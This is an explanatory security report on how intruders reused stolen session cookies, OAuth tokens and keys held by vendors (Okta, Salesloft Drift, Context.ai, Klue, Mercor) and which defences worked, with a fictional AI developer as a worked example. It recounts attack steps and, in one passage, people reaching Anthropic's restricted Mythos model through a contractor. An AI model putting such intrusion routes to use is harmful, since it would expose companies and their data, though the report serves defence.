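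BeyondTrust (2023) had the strictest rules of the three, or at least described them best. The intruder used the stolen cookie within 30 minutes of the upload, from an IP address in Malaysia. BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open Okta's administrator console, so Okta refused access. The intruder then used the same cookie to send commands through Okta's API, the interface for programs, where the device rule didn't apply. This created an account called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to blend in with real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected the activity, and its staff disabled the account before anyone used it.

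Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, write that Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified the company, and that the intruder reached no customer data or systems. But Cloudflare missed some of the stolen credentials, and an intruder used them to get back in that November.

The attack on Cloudflare came after Okta had revoked the tokens in the stolen recordings that it knew of, on 17 October. On 18 October Okta discovered that its log was missing the intruder's final hours. The next day it found more stolen files, revoked the tokens in those, and identified Cloudflare as a target. Cloudflare's recording was probably among the files that Okta had missed.

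All three companies sell security products, and all three caught the intruder. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare also credit products they sell. The other two customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked had published nothing by early November 2023, so outsiders could not tell what they lost or how they discovered the intrusion. The published accounts therefore aren't enough to establish how often any of these defences works, or that companies with them do better than companies without. It is also unclear from the accounts why the intruder hijacked sessions at only five of the 134 customers, though many of the files may not have been recordings, and some tokens had presumably expired.

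But one case is enough to show that a defence can fail. BeyondTrust's device rule did not cover the API, and neither its FIDO2 login nor its monitoring stopped the intruder from creating an account. BeyondTrust had some incentive to blame Okta, but its account is consistent with the session controls Okta later introduced, which cover API requests as well as web pages.

### Stripping tokens before upload

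The intruder could not have used the recordings to hijack any of the five customers' sessions if the live tokens had been removed first, however badly Okta protected its support system. The customer has to make sure the tokens are gone, but software now automates much of the removal.

Chrome leaves cookies and authorization headers out of exported recordings unless the user changes a setting, following a change described in Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default*. An authorization header is the part of a request that often carries a key or token. Okta's support portal also removes cookie values in the customer's browser before upload, according to Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces*. A customer's security team can also block uploads of uncleaned recordings to any outside service. Cloudflare's *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (2026) describes a filter that blocks these uploads and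 can send the employee to a cleaning tool.

Removing credentials from a recording may also remove information that support engineers need. The data-science software company Posit tells customers in *What is a HAR file?* that its engineers need the removed headers for most cases, and explains how to put them back. SailPoint, which sells identity software, refuses recordings that customers haven't cleaned. These opposite policies suggest that whether engineers need the headers depends on the product, though some support teams may not have adapted to working without them.

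A compromise is to remove only a token's signature. Many tokens contain readable facts about the user followed by a cryptographic signature, which the server checks. Johnson describes a free Cloudflare tool that can remove the signature from tokens for one of Cloudflare's products. An engineer can still read the rest of the token, but a server will reject it.

Automatic cleaning can also miss secrets, such as a password in a field with an unusual name. Okta's *How to Sanitize a HTTP Trace File Automatically* warns that the portal doesn't clean compressed files or email attachments. Okta says the customer is solely responsible for finding and removing secrets, so whoever recorded the file should search it for any password they typed while recording.

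### Ending the recorded session

The person who made the recording can sign out before uploading it, which means logging in one extra time. An engineer can still read the cookies in the file. This may resolve much of the conflict over stripping, since Posit's engineers could have their headers without getting a working session. Signing out won't help if the engineer needs to reproduce the fault in the live session.

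Signing out afterwards may be too late, because the intruder at BeyondTrust acted in less than 30 minutes. It also fails if the website only deletes the browser's cookie and leaves the session open on the server. A recording may also contain other credentials, such as an API key, that keep working after the user signs out. The University of Alaska's *Generate a HAR file for Troubleshooting* tells users to end their sessions and change their passwords.

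Automatic time limits on sessions are a fallback for people who forget to end them. In January 2024 Okta limited administrator sessions to 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity. The 12-hour limit would not have stopped the intruder at BeyondTrust. The 15-minute limit might have, but only if the administrator had stopped working after uploading the file.

### Tying a session to a network or device

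A service can end a session when requests start arriving from somewhere new. *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* (Winterford, 2024) describes two versions of this control that Okta offers. One ends the session if the network operator changes, such as the internet provider or hosting company, and the other ends it if the exact network address changes. Okta had to build these controls, and a customer's administrators have to make sure they are on.

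Either version would very probably have stopped the attacks on 1Password and BeyondTrust. The 1Password employee had uploaded the recording over hotel Wi-Fi, and the intruder connected through a server at the hosting company LeaseWeb. BeyondTrust saw someone use its administrator's session from Malaysia, where the administrator had no history of working.

The looser check doesn't stop an intruder who uses the same internet provider as the administrator. The stricter one fails if the intruder can send traffic through the administrator's office network, and it logs people out more often, for instance when they move from Wi-Fi to a phone connection. The inconvenience of the looser check seems tolerable, since more than 9,000 organizations switched it on within three months.

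Device binding relies on a secret key in the computer's security chip instead. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how Chrome does this. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome gets a new one by proving that it has the key. A copied cookie soon expires, and the thief can't renew it because the key never leaves the chip. Google designed this to counter malware on users' computers, but it should protect a cookie in a recording just as well.

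Websites have to add support for this method. Chrome made it publicly available on Windows in April 2026, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for users of Google's workplace software in Chrome on Windows. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure. According to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, if the chip is busy or the website's renewal page is down, Chrome falls back to a long-lived cookie where the website still uses one. A recording could capture that cookie.

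### Asking for a fresh login

Okta kept the intruder out of the dashboard in the attacks on both 1Password and BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust explains that Okta treats opening the dashboard as a new sign-in and asks again for the second check, which the intruder couldn't pass. Requiring that check again can also protect sensitive changes. Okta's Protected Actions feature does this for changes such as adding an outside login service, so it would probably have stopped the intruder's attempt to create a way back into 1Password.

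The vendor has to build the prompt, and the customer has to choose where it appears. Each prompt takes an administrator a few seconds, but too many can teach people to approve them without thinking. Changes left off the protected list won't trigger a prompt. Winterford describes prompts in the administrator console, but BeyondTrust's intruder created the account through the API. A customer should send a command directly to the API to test whether a copied cookie can still make protected changes.

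### Limiting who can open support files

Only the vendor can decide which of its staff and programs may open a customer's files. If Okta's service account had been able to open only the cases assigned to it, its password would not have exposed the files of 134 customers. Limiting accounts to their assigned cases slows support, since an engineer who takes over a case at the end of a shift needs new permission. The limit fails when the vendor exempts accounts that run automated tasks across every case, as Okta's account apparently did.

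Okta hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no further malicious activity. Okta also later changed how long its support system keeps data and how it gives customers' administrators access. Shorter retention protects old recordings, but an intruder was already inside the system and could use BeyondTrust's recording within half an hour. A customer can ask which people can open its files, but it can't easily check the vendor's answer. Removing the tokens from a recording is safer because the customer controls that step.

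### What Okta made the default

Most of the new controls were optional at first.

| Control | First offered | Default |
|---|---|---|
| End an administrator's session when the network operator changes | October 2023 | All business customers by early 2024 |
| Limit administrator sessions to 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle | January 2024 | All customers from January 2024 |
| End an administrator's session when the network address changes | February 2024 | New customers from August 2024 |
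| Require a fresh login for sensitive changes | February 2024 | New customers from April 2025 |

Winterford dates the first default to 23 October 2023, but early 2024 is more likely. Okta's root-cause report in November described the control as something customers could switch on, and BeyondTrust wrote in December that it was still off by default. Winterford also says that early uptake gave Okta the confidence to switch it on for everyone, which suggests it was optional at first.

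*Okta's Secure by Design Pledge* (Bradbury, 2025) lists the last two defaults as settings for new customers, so a company that already used Okta at the time of the breach should check that both are on. Okta now requires a second check from everyone who opens the administrator console. It has also begun prompting administrators to set an address allowlist for each new API token. Okta's *Device-Bound Single Sign-On* describes a feature that ties a login to a computer's hardware. Okta has since listed the feature as generally available on Windows and macOS, but customers have to set it up.

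### A rule for Calder's recordings

Calder, the fictional AI developer, could give its IT staff the following procedure for any recording that a vendor requests:

1. Reproduce the fault with a test account that has as few permissions as possible, and make the recording there.
2. Sign out of the account.
3. Export the recording with Chrome's default settings, and search it for passwords and keys.
4. Upload it through the vendor's support portal, uncompressed. Never email it.

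If the vendor insists on full headers, Calder can switch them back on for that one file once someone has ended the session and replaced any API key the file contains. If a fault appears only for a full administrator, Calder should share its screen with the engineer and keep the recording on its own machines.

Calder also receives recordings, because developers who use its models may send them to its support desk. These files can contain the developers' API keys, which might stay valid for months. The 30-day deletion rule doesn't help if a thief copies a key on the first day, so the upload form should remove keys in the developer's browser, before the file reaches Calder or its support-desk vendor.

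## Restricting the keys and app connections that vendors keep

Okta's customers could have removed the live tokens from their support files without losing much, but many vendors can't work without a live credential. A chat tool, for example, needs one to file enquiries in a customer's Salesforce account, including at night when nobody is logged in. The customer therefore has to limit what a thief could do with a copy of the credential.

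### How a connected app keeps its access

An employee can connect an outside app to company data in under a minute:

1. The employee clicks "Connect" in the app, which sends their browser to Google, Salesforce or whichever service holds the data.
2. The employee logs in there, with a second check if the company requires one.
3. The service lists the permissions that the app wants, and the employee approves them.
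4. The service issues two tokens to the app. The access token opens the data, often for about an hour. The refresh token lets the app obtain new access tokens.
5. The app uses the refresh token each time an access token expires.

The app stores its tokens on its own servers (Agarwal, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, 2026). Logging off ends the employee's own session, but the app's tokens keep working. They also keep working after a password change, though some services make exceptions (Trend Micro, *The Vercel Breach*, 2026).

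The second login check happens in step 2. Nobody is present in step 5 to enter a phone code, so the service doesn't ask for one. A thief with the refresh token starts at step 5, which is why Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) warns that stolen tokens can give lasting access without a password or a second check. The app usually has to send its own secret along with the refresh token, but the vendor keeps both on its servers, where an intruder can often take them together.

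A second check would have done more in the 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers, where the attacker logged in with stolen passwords.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft makes software for sales teams. Its Drift product puts a chatbot on a customer's website and connects it to the customer's Salesforce account and other services.

Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its source code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives these findings from Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated.

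The intruder used those tokens from 8 to 18 August to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

The intruder queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched the stolen text for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Amazon's long-term keys begin with AKIA, so they are easy to find in a large amount of text. Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted to harvest credentials. A chatbot's token could therefore give the intruder access to a company's cloud account if somebody had pasted a key into a support case.

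The most detailed account from a victim is by Cloudflare (2025), which used Salesforce to handle customer support.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the intruder did at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the limits on automated queries |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
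| 17th, 11:11 | Began copying the text of the support cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | Finished copying and deleted the export job |

The copying took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. It saw no suspicious activity involving them.

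### Address allowlists

Okta also used Drift, and the intruder tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because they came from an IP address that Okta had not authorized. Okta's chief security officer described "a short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop. Okta found the attempts in its logs and later matched them to details Google had published about the attacker.

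This is good evidence that the allowlist stopped those attempts. It comes from a company that sells login security, but the other reports are consistent with it. Cloudflare's intruder logged in from two rented servers, one at Amazon and one at the hosting company DigitalOcean. Clari/Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and it lists both servers as malicious. Cloudflare doesn't describe its address settings at the time, but its Salesforce account can't have been enforcing an allowlist of Drift's addresses, because the logins succeeded. Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions for this kind of connection.

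An allowlist requires the vendor to publish the addresses its servers use and an administrator to enter them in Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift's addresses were available before the attack. Gainsight's were also available before attackers stole tokens from that customer-management tool in the autumn, putting more than 200 organizations at risk. Okta used Gainsight too and credits the same controls with protecting it. But it reports no blocked attempt in that case, so the Drift case is better evidence that the controls work.

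The main drawback of address restrictions is the labour they require. CyberScoop explains that many companies skip them because they take a lot of work to set up and need help from every vendor involved. Okta wanted its allowlist to cover employees as well as programs, so it also had to send all staff traffic through a private network with fixed addresses. Some services don't offer allowlists. If a vendor moves to new servers without warning, its connection will be refused until somebody updates the list.

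An administrator also has to repeat the work for each app. Tanium, a security company, said that the Drift attackers had obtained its credentials and might have read its Salesforce data, according to Cyber Daily. Ten months later FINRA named Tanium among the victims of the breach at Klue.

An allowlist can be too broad to help. Drift ran in Amazon's cloud, and so did one of the intruder's servers. A customer that had allowed all of Amazon's addresses because that was easier than finding Drift's would also have let in the intruder's server.

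An allowlist also fails when the intruder sends requests from the vendor's own network. Intruders connected to Klue's servers from outside and ran commands on them (Huntress, 2026). Their queries to customers' Salesforce accounts seem to have come from elsewhere, so an allowlist would probably have blocked them. But the intruders could have run the same queries from Klue's servers, and Salesforce would have accepted those.

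The intruder at Drift may have had the same option. They had been inside Drift's cloud environment, but Okta reports no second attempt from there. With hundreds of other customers' tokens to use, they had little reason to try. Okta's allowlist probably succeeded partly because few other customers had one. If most did, attackers would probably put more effort into working from the vendor's network. Allowlists would still be worth having, because that approach takes longer and gives the vendor more chance to notice.

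### An outside AI tool at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, suffered a breach in April 2026 through a company it had never hired, whereas the companies that lost data through Drift had chosen to use it.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched a consumer AI tool that produced documents, presentations and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer, so there was no contract to review and probably no invoice that would have revealed the connection.

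Trend Micro traces the attack to February 2026, when malware that steals passwords and tokens infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's cloud environment and took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the consumer tool. Context.ai noticed the break-in, brought in a forensic firm and shut the environment down. It didn't learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the tokens had probably been stolen too.

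Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and read secrets that customers had stored. Vercel calls those customers "a limited subset" and later found a small number of others. It has not explained every step, and Trend Micro notes that how the attacker got from the Google account to the internal systems is unknown.

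### Administrator approval of apps

A company that uses Google Workspace can decide which outside apps its staff may connect. If it requires approval, an employee can't connect an app until an administrator agrees. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad permissions without such approval.

If Vercel had required administrator approval for the app and refused it, Context.ai would have had no token to Vercel's Google accounts, and the attacker would have needed another way in. But a busy administrator might have approved even a free consumer tool that asked for broad access, because many companies were encouraging staff to try AI tools at the time. The administrator could also have approved a smaller set of permissions, such as access to a few chosen documents, if the tool allowed it.

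Requiring an administrator to approve app connections does little to prevent theft through a product that the company wants. The victims of the Drift and Klue thefts used those products for their work, so an administrator would presumably have approved them.

Existing connections can also be exempt from a new rule. In September 2025 Salesforce began to block apps that no administrator had installed. According to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025), people who had already authorized an app could in most cases keep using it. An administrator who starts requiring approval for apps should therefore list the existing connections and cancel the ones that nobody can justify. Trend Micro suggests cancelling access for any app unused for more than 90 days.

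Approval causes delays because someone has to read each request. Staff who wait a week for an answer may use a personal account instead, where the company can't see what they do. An approval process for 600 people probably has to give answers within a day or two and include a list of tools that are already acceptable.

### Marking stored secrets as sensitive

The attacker at Vercel was after environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it is built or run. Developers often use them to store database passwords and API keys. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables.

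Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as sensitive. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the company encrypted all variables, but its systems could decrypt the sensitive ones only during a build. The others remained readable afterwards, so an intruder with enough access could retrieve them in plain text despite the encryption, as happened on the MOVEit servers.

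Vercel told customers to assume that any secret they had not marked as sensitive might have been exposed, and to replace those secrets first. Customers who had marked their secrets as sensitive probably had much less work to do after the breach.

Many had not, presumably because the marking was off by default and somebody had to remember it for every secret. Later in April, Vercel changed its command-line tool so that new variables for live and preview sites are sensitive unless the developer opts out. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes a later change that replaced the marking with a choice between two types. Nobody can view a Secret after saving it, while a Config value stays readable.

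This is less convenient for developers, who can't look up a forgotten value and have to replace it. The protection fails if someone files a password as Config, and variables from before the change need checking by hand. It also can't hide a secret from the program that uses it, so an intruder who can change the program's code can make it print the secret.

### Narrow scope

A credential's scope limits what a thief can steal with it. In Salesforce, the permissions of the account that the app uses also limit this.

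The clearest example is a smaller theft in the Drift campaign. Some customers had connected their email to Drift, and on 9 August the intruder used the tokens for that connection to read mail in Google accounts. Larsen and colleagues report that this affected "a very small number" of accounts. The intruder could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same companies.

The Klue thefts also show how scope limits what intruders can take. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found that some of the intruders' queries failed because the account had no permission to read that type of record. Huntress believes that the intruders exported everything they could open. The files stolen from Huntress included records from a payment connection that it had installed but never used.

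Cloudflare's credential seems to have given access to more data than the intruder wanted. The intruder counted accounts, contacts and users, then copied only the support cases. A chatbot that files new enquiries may not need to read old cases, and a credential that could create cases but not read them would have been of little use to this intruder.

Vendors tend to ask for more permissions than they need, so working out which ones are necessary takes time. One way is to start with very few permissions in a test account and add more until the product works. A later update may need another permission, and the connection will break until someone grants it. Some services offer only broad choices, such as reading all files or none.

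Limiting a vendor's access to certain data doesn't prevent harm if that data is dangerous to lose. Although Salesforce permissions can let an app read support cases and not sales contacts, they can't block an API key pasted into a case while allowing the ordinary text around it.

### Short life

A short-lived credential limits how long a stolen copy works once the thief has lost access to the place where the vendor keeps it.

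A one-hour limit would not have protected Cloudflare's support cases, because the attackers copied them in less than four minutes. Attackers may also be getting faster, which would let them take more data in an hour. Trend Micro reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers who breached his company, citing their "surprising velocity". This was his impression, not a forensic finding.

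The refresh token matters more than the access token, because a thief who can keep renewing an access token gets around most of the protection of having it expire after an hour. The intruders at Klue used stolen integration credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens, according to Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data*. Datadog Security Labs saw refresh tokens in use at only some of the victims.

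After the Drift breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week. The intruder had first logged in about four and a half days before exporting the data. Replacing the credential at a fixed time each week would have had roughly a 65% chance of locking the intruder out during that period. But an intruder who knew about the weekly change would probably have exported the data on the first day.

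Rotating a credential also fails while the intruder is still inside the vendor's systems, because the vendor receives the new one and the intruder can steal it too. Mandiant's timeline for the Drift intrusion runs until 5 September, more than two weeks after Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce tokens.

Frequent key changes need automation. If a renewal fails at night, the connection stops working until someone fixes it, and a team that has been through this a few times may ask for permanent keys again.

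### Tokens bound to the client's own key

A bound token works only for the program that requested it. Okta recommends a standard for this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession):

1. The vendor's program creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an access token, the service ties the token to the public key.
3. With each request for data, the program sends the token and a short message signed with the private key. The message names the request and the time.
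4. The service checks the signature, and refuses the request if it doesn't match the token.

Someone who has copied only the token can't produce the signature. An older method, mutual TLS, has the program prove its identity with a certificate when it opens the connection. Device-bound cookies in Chrome use a similar idea, but they protect a person's browser.

Binding would have made the stolen Drift tokens useless by themselves. Whether it would have stopped the thefts depends on where Drift kept the private key. The intruder took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment and could presumably have copied a key file stored beside them. A hardware module that signs messages without releasing the key would be much safer. An intruder who can run commands on the vendor's servers, as at Klue, could still use the module to sign requests, but only until the vendor cut off the intruder's access.

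The published accounts of these thefts describe no attempt to use a bound token, so the argument for binding rests on how it is designed to work. Okta also sells products that support it. The vendor and the service holding the data both have to build binding in, so a customer can ask for it and prefer vendors that offer it, but can't turn it on alone. Where the service offers an allowlist, that is usually the quicker option.

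### One credential per vendor and purpose

If three vendors share a key, someone who steals it from one of them gets the access meant for all three. The log won't show which vendor made a request, and cancelling the key cuts off all three, which many companies will hesitate to do during a working day.

If each vendor and each job has a separate credential, an administrator can cancel one without breaking the others. Cloudflare's staff could disable the Drift user account on its own, though they also disconnected every other outside app as a precaution. Separate credentials also help investigators know what to search for. Salesforce's logs recorded the thieves' queries at Klue's customers under the name "Klue Battlecards", according to Datadog Security Labs.

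After the Drift breach, Salesloft disabled all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the secrets that identified Drift to other services. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, and Clari/Salesloft told them to cancel each key themselves in the other company's product. A customer that had used one key for Drift and several other tools would have had to reconnect them all.

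Having more credentials makes it easier to lose track of one, and intruders can use a forgotten credential that still works. Huntress reports that the intruders apparently entered Klue with a credential that the company had created for a prototype connection and then abandoned without cancelling. Each credential should have a named owner and expire on a set date unless the owner renews it.

Separate credentials don't help much if one vendor stores them all together. Klue connected to nine other services, and FINRA describes the theft of tokens used for those connections. A customer that had given Klue a different token for each service could still have lost several in the same break-in.

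### A permanent key to 40 data stores

Suppose Calder, the fictional AI developer, hires a company to test its models. The testers need to read results in one of Calder's 40 data stores, but an engineer in a hurry gives them a permanent key to all 40. The problem extends beyond sales tools, since the inference provider Fireworks AI also held keys from its customers.

Each store holds 2 terabytes. A thief copies the key from the testers' systems and can download 1 terabyte an hour. Calder notices after 30 days and cancels the key.

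| Key | What it opens | How long a stolen copy works | Most that the thief can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, all stores | 40 stores | 30 days | 80 terabytes |
| One-hour, all stores | 40 stores | Up to 1 hour | 1 terabyte, from any store |
| Permanent, one store | 1 store | 30 days | 2 terabytes, plus new results |
| One-hour, one store | 1 store | Up to 1 hour | 1 terabyte |

The thief needs 80 hours to empty all the stores with the permanent key and has 720 hours to do it. With the one-hour key to one store, the thief can take at most half of what that store holds. The average is a quarter, because a key stolen at a random moment has, on average, half an hour left.

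In this example, the key's short life seems to limit the loss as much as its narrow scope does, but that depends on the size of the data. If each store held 20 gigabytes of text, all 40 would hold 800 gigabytes, and the thief could copy everything in 48 minutes. The thief could then take as much with a one-hour key to all stores as with a permanent one, while a key to one store would expose only 20 gigabytes however long it lasted. A short life protects large files, such as training data or model weights, better than it protects the text of support cases or research notes.

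The table also applies only if the thief steals one key and leaves. A thief who stays in the testers' systems for ten days and collects each new key as it arrives can copy the whole store in two hours. The one-hour key is no better than a permanent key to the same store until the testers remove the intruder. After that, the last stolen key expires within an hour, but the permanent key would work for another 20 days.

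An allowlist would block requests made with the copied key from the thief's own machine, but not from the testers' servers. To guard against those, Calder has to limit what the key can reach. It could copy the results the testers need into a separate store and issue a key that can read that store and do nothing else. Then even an intruder who controlled the testers' whole network couldn't reach the other 39 stores.

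## Limiting what contractors and data vendors can see of an AI developer

Calder can hide 39 of its 40 data stores from the company that tests its models, but the testers still have to read the results in the last one. Similarly, people who write and grade training data have to see the data they work on, which shows what a developer is trying to build.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists for these jobs, and says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a former journalist who goes by Katya. On Katya's first project, several hundred people in a Slack channel wrote questions that someone might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours.

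Developers pay for these lists of criteria because a computer can test whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. With the criteria, a developer can score a model's advertisements and train it to write better ones. The criteria therefore come close to describing how the developer wants its next model to behave, and a rival that stole them could use them directly to train its own model.

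A data vendor also learns from task instructions which skills a developer thinks its models lack. The answers that workers grade may come from an unreleased model. The vendor may also hold private chats. Katya's second project involved grading conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. A vendor also knows the names of the projects and when each one starts and stops. It keeps files on its workers because it has to verify their identities and pay them. Mercor required Katya to pass a background check and install monitoring software.

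### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack on Mercor began when the hacking group TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security holes. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically on their code. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there, so the compromised Trivy could read them.

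At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python code, and they uploaded a second soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, both versions searched the machines they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a server that didn't belong to LiteLLM.

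Mercor used LiteLLM, and the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, according to the *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that Mercor sent to workers in June. The intruder downloaded data. On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ announced on Telegram that it was selling Mercor's data, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*. By 1 April Mercor had confirmed the breach, becoming the first organization to publicly acknowledge that it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun to work with Lapsus$.

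The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and the first lawsuit against Mercor both date the malicious releases to 27 March. LiteLLM's date of 24 March is much more likely, since Mercor says the intruder's access began that day. LiteLLM last updated the main text of its notice on 27 March, which may explain the error.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and records the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and blocked the packages. The malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads in that period. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a later estimate that the packages may have exposed credentials from more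 than 2,500 organizations.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

Most of the circulating figures come from Lapsus$, which was trying to sell the data and so had an incentive to make it sound valuable.

| | Mercor's account | Claims and unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malware in LiteLLM | A stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service |
| Amount taken | No figure | About 4 terabytes |
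| Workers' data | The intruder downloaded personal information | A 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |
| Source code | No comment | 939 gigabytes |
| Customers' projects | No comment | Datasets and details of secret AI projects |

The two explanations of the way in are compatible. The malware collected credentials, and a Tailscale credential may have been among them.

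Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected and didn't answer specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. The group published samples that seemed to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they don't confirm the total.

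The public evidence is weakest on the customers' projects, which an AI developer would most want to know about. The Next Web, relying on reporting by Wired, says that the breach may have exposed how several developers select and label their training data. Projects run in Slack channels, as Katya's was, leave instructions in the vendor's chat history. If the Slack sample was genuine, at least some task instructions probably leaked.

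### How the customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but didn't pause its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Each company presumably knew more than it said about what Mercor held, so their responses may have differed as much because of their exposure as because of how cautious they were.

The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was in early talks to raise money at twice its October 2025 valuation. A developer probably can't rely on the fear of losing customers to make a data vendor careful.

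A vendor may also serve the developer's competitors. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and that Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, so their founders' criticism is weak evidence. But a specialist who has spent months learning what one developer considers a good answer may well use that knowledge on the next project, and no security control will prevent this.

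### Access to a restricted model through a contractor

On 7 April 2026, a week after Mercor confirmed its breach, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organizations so that they could fix their own software first.

A small group in a private online chat was using Mythos the same day. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. This is the only reported case of someone using the Mercor data against a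 developer. The claim that the group used this data comes from Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic's statement didn't mention Mercor.

Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment or affected its core systems, though it was still investigating, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group described its motive as curiosity, and there was no sign that it had used the model for attacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the access began.

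The group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers, and Anthropic could end this by closing the route. There is no indication that the group obtained the model's weights, which Anthropic could not have taken back. Still, Anthropic had meant to restrict this kind of use. A hostile group that spent two weeks asking Mythos for flaws in widely used software would keep the answers after losing access.

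### Giving each vendor part of the work

A developer can spread its projects over several data vendors so that none of them sees everything. Dividing the work by subject is fairly easy, with law going to one vendor and programming to another. A single project is harder to divide because whoever writes the grading criteria has to read the questions.

Spreading projects across vendors doesn't reduce how much a developer loses on average. Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of a breach in a given year, the breaches are independent, and a breach exposes everything the vendor holds.

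| Vendors with equal shares | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 10% |

With four vendors, the developer will deal with breaches more than three times as often but will almost never lose the whole collection. This is worthwhile if the projects reveal much more together than separately, as they might if, combined, they show a plan for the next model. Using four vendors doesn't protect the workers, since a stolen passport scan is equally harmful whichever vendor lost it.

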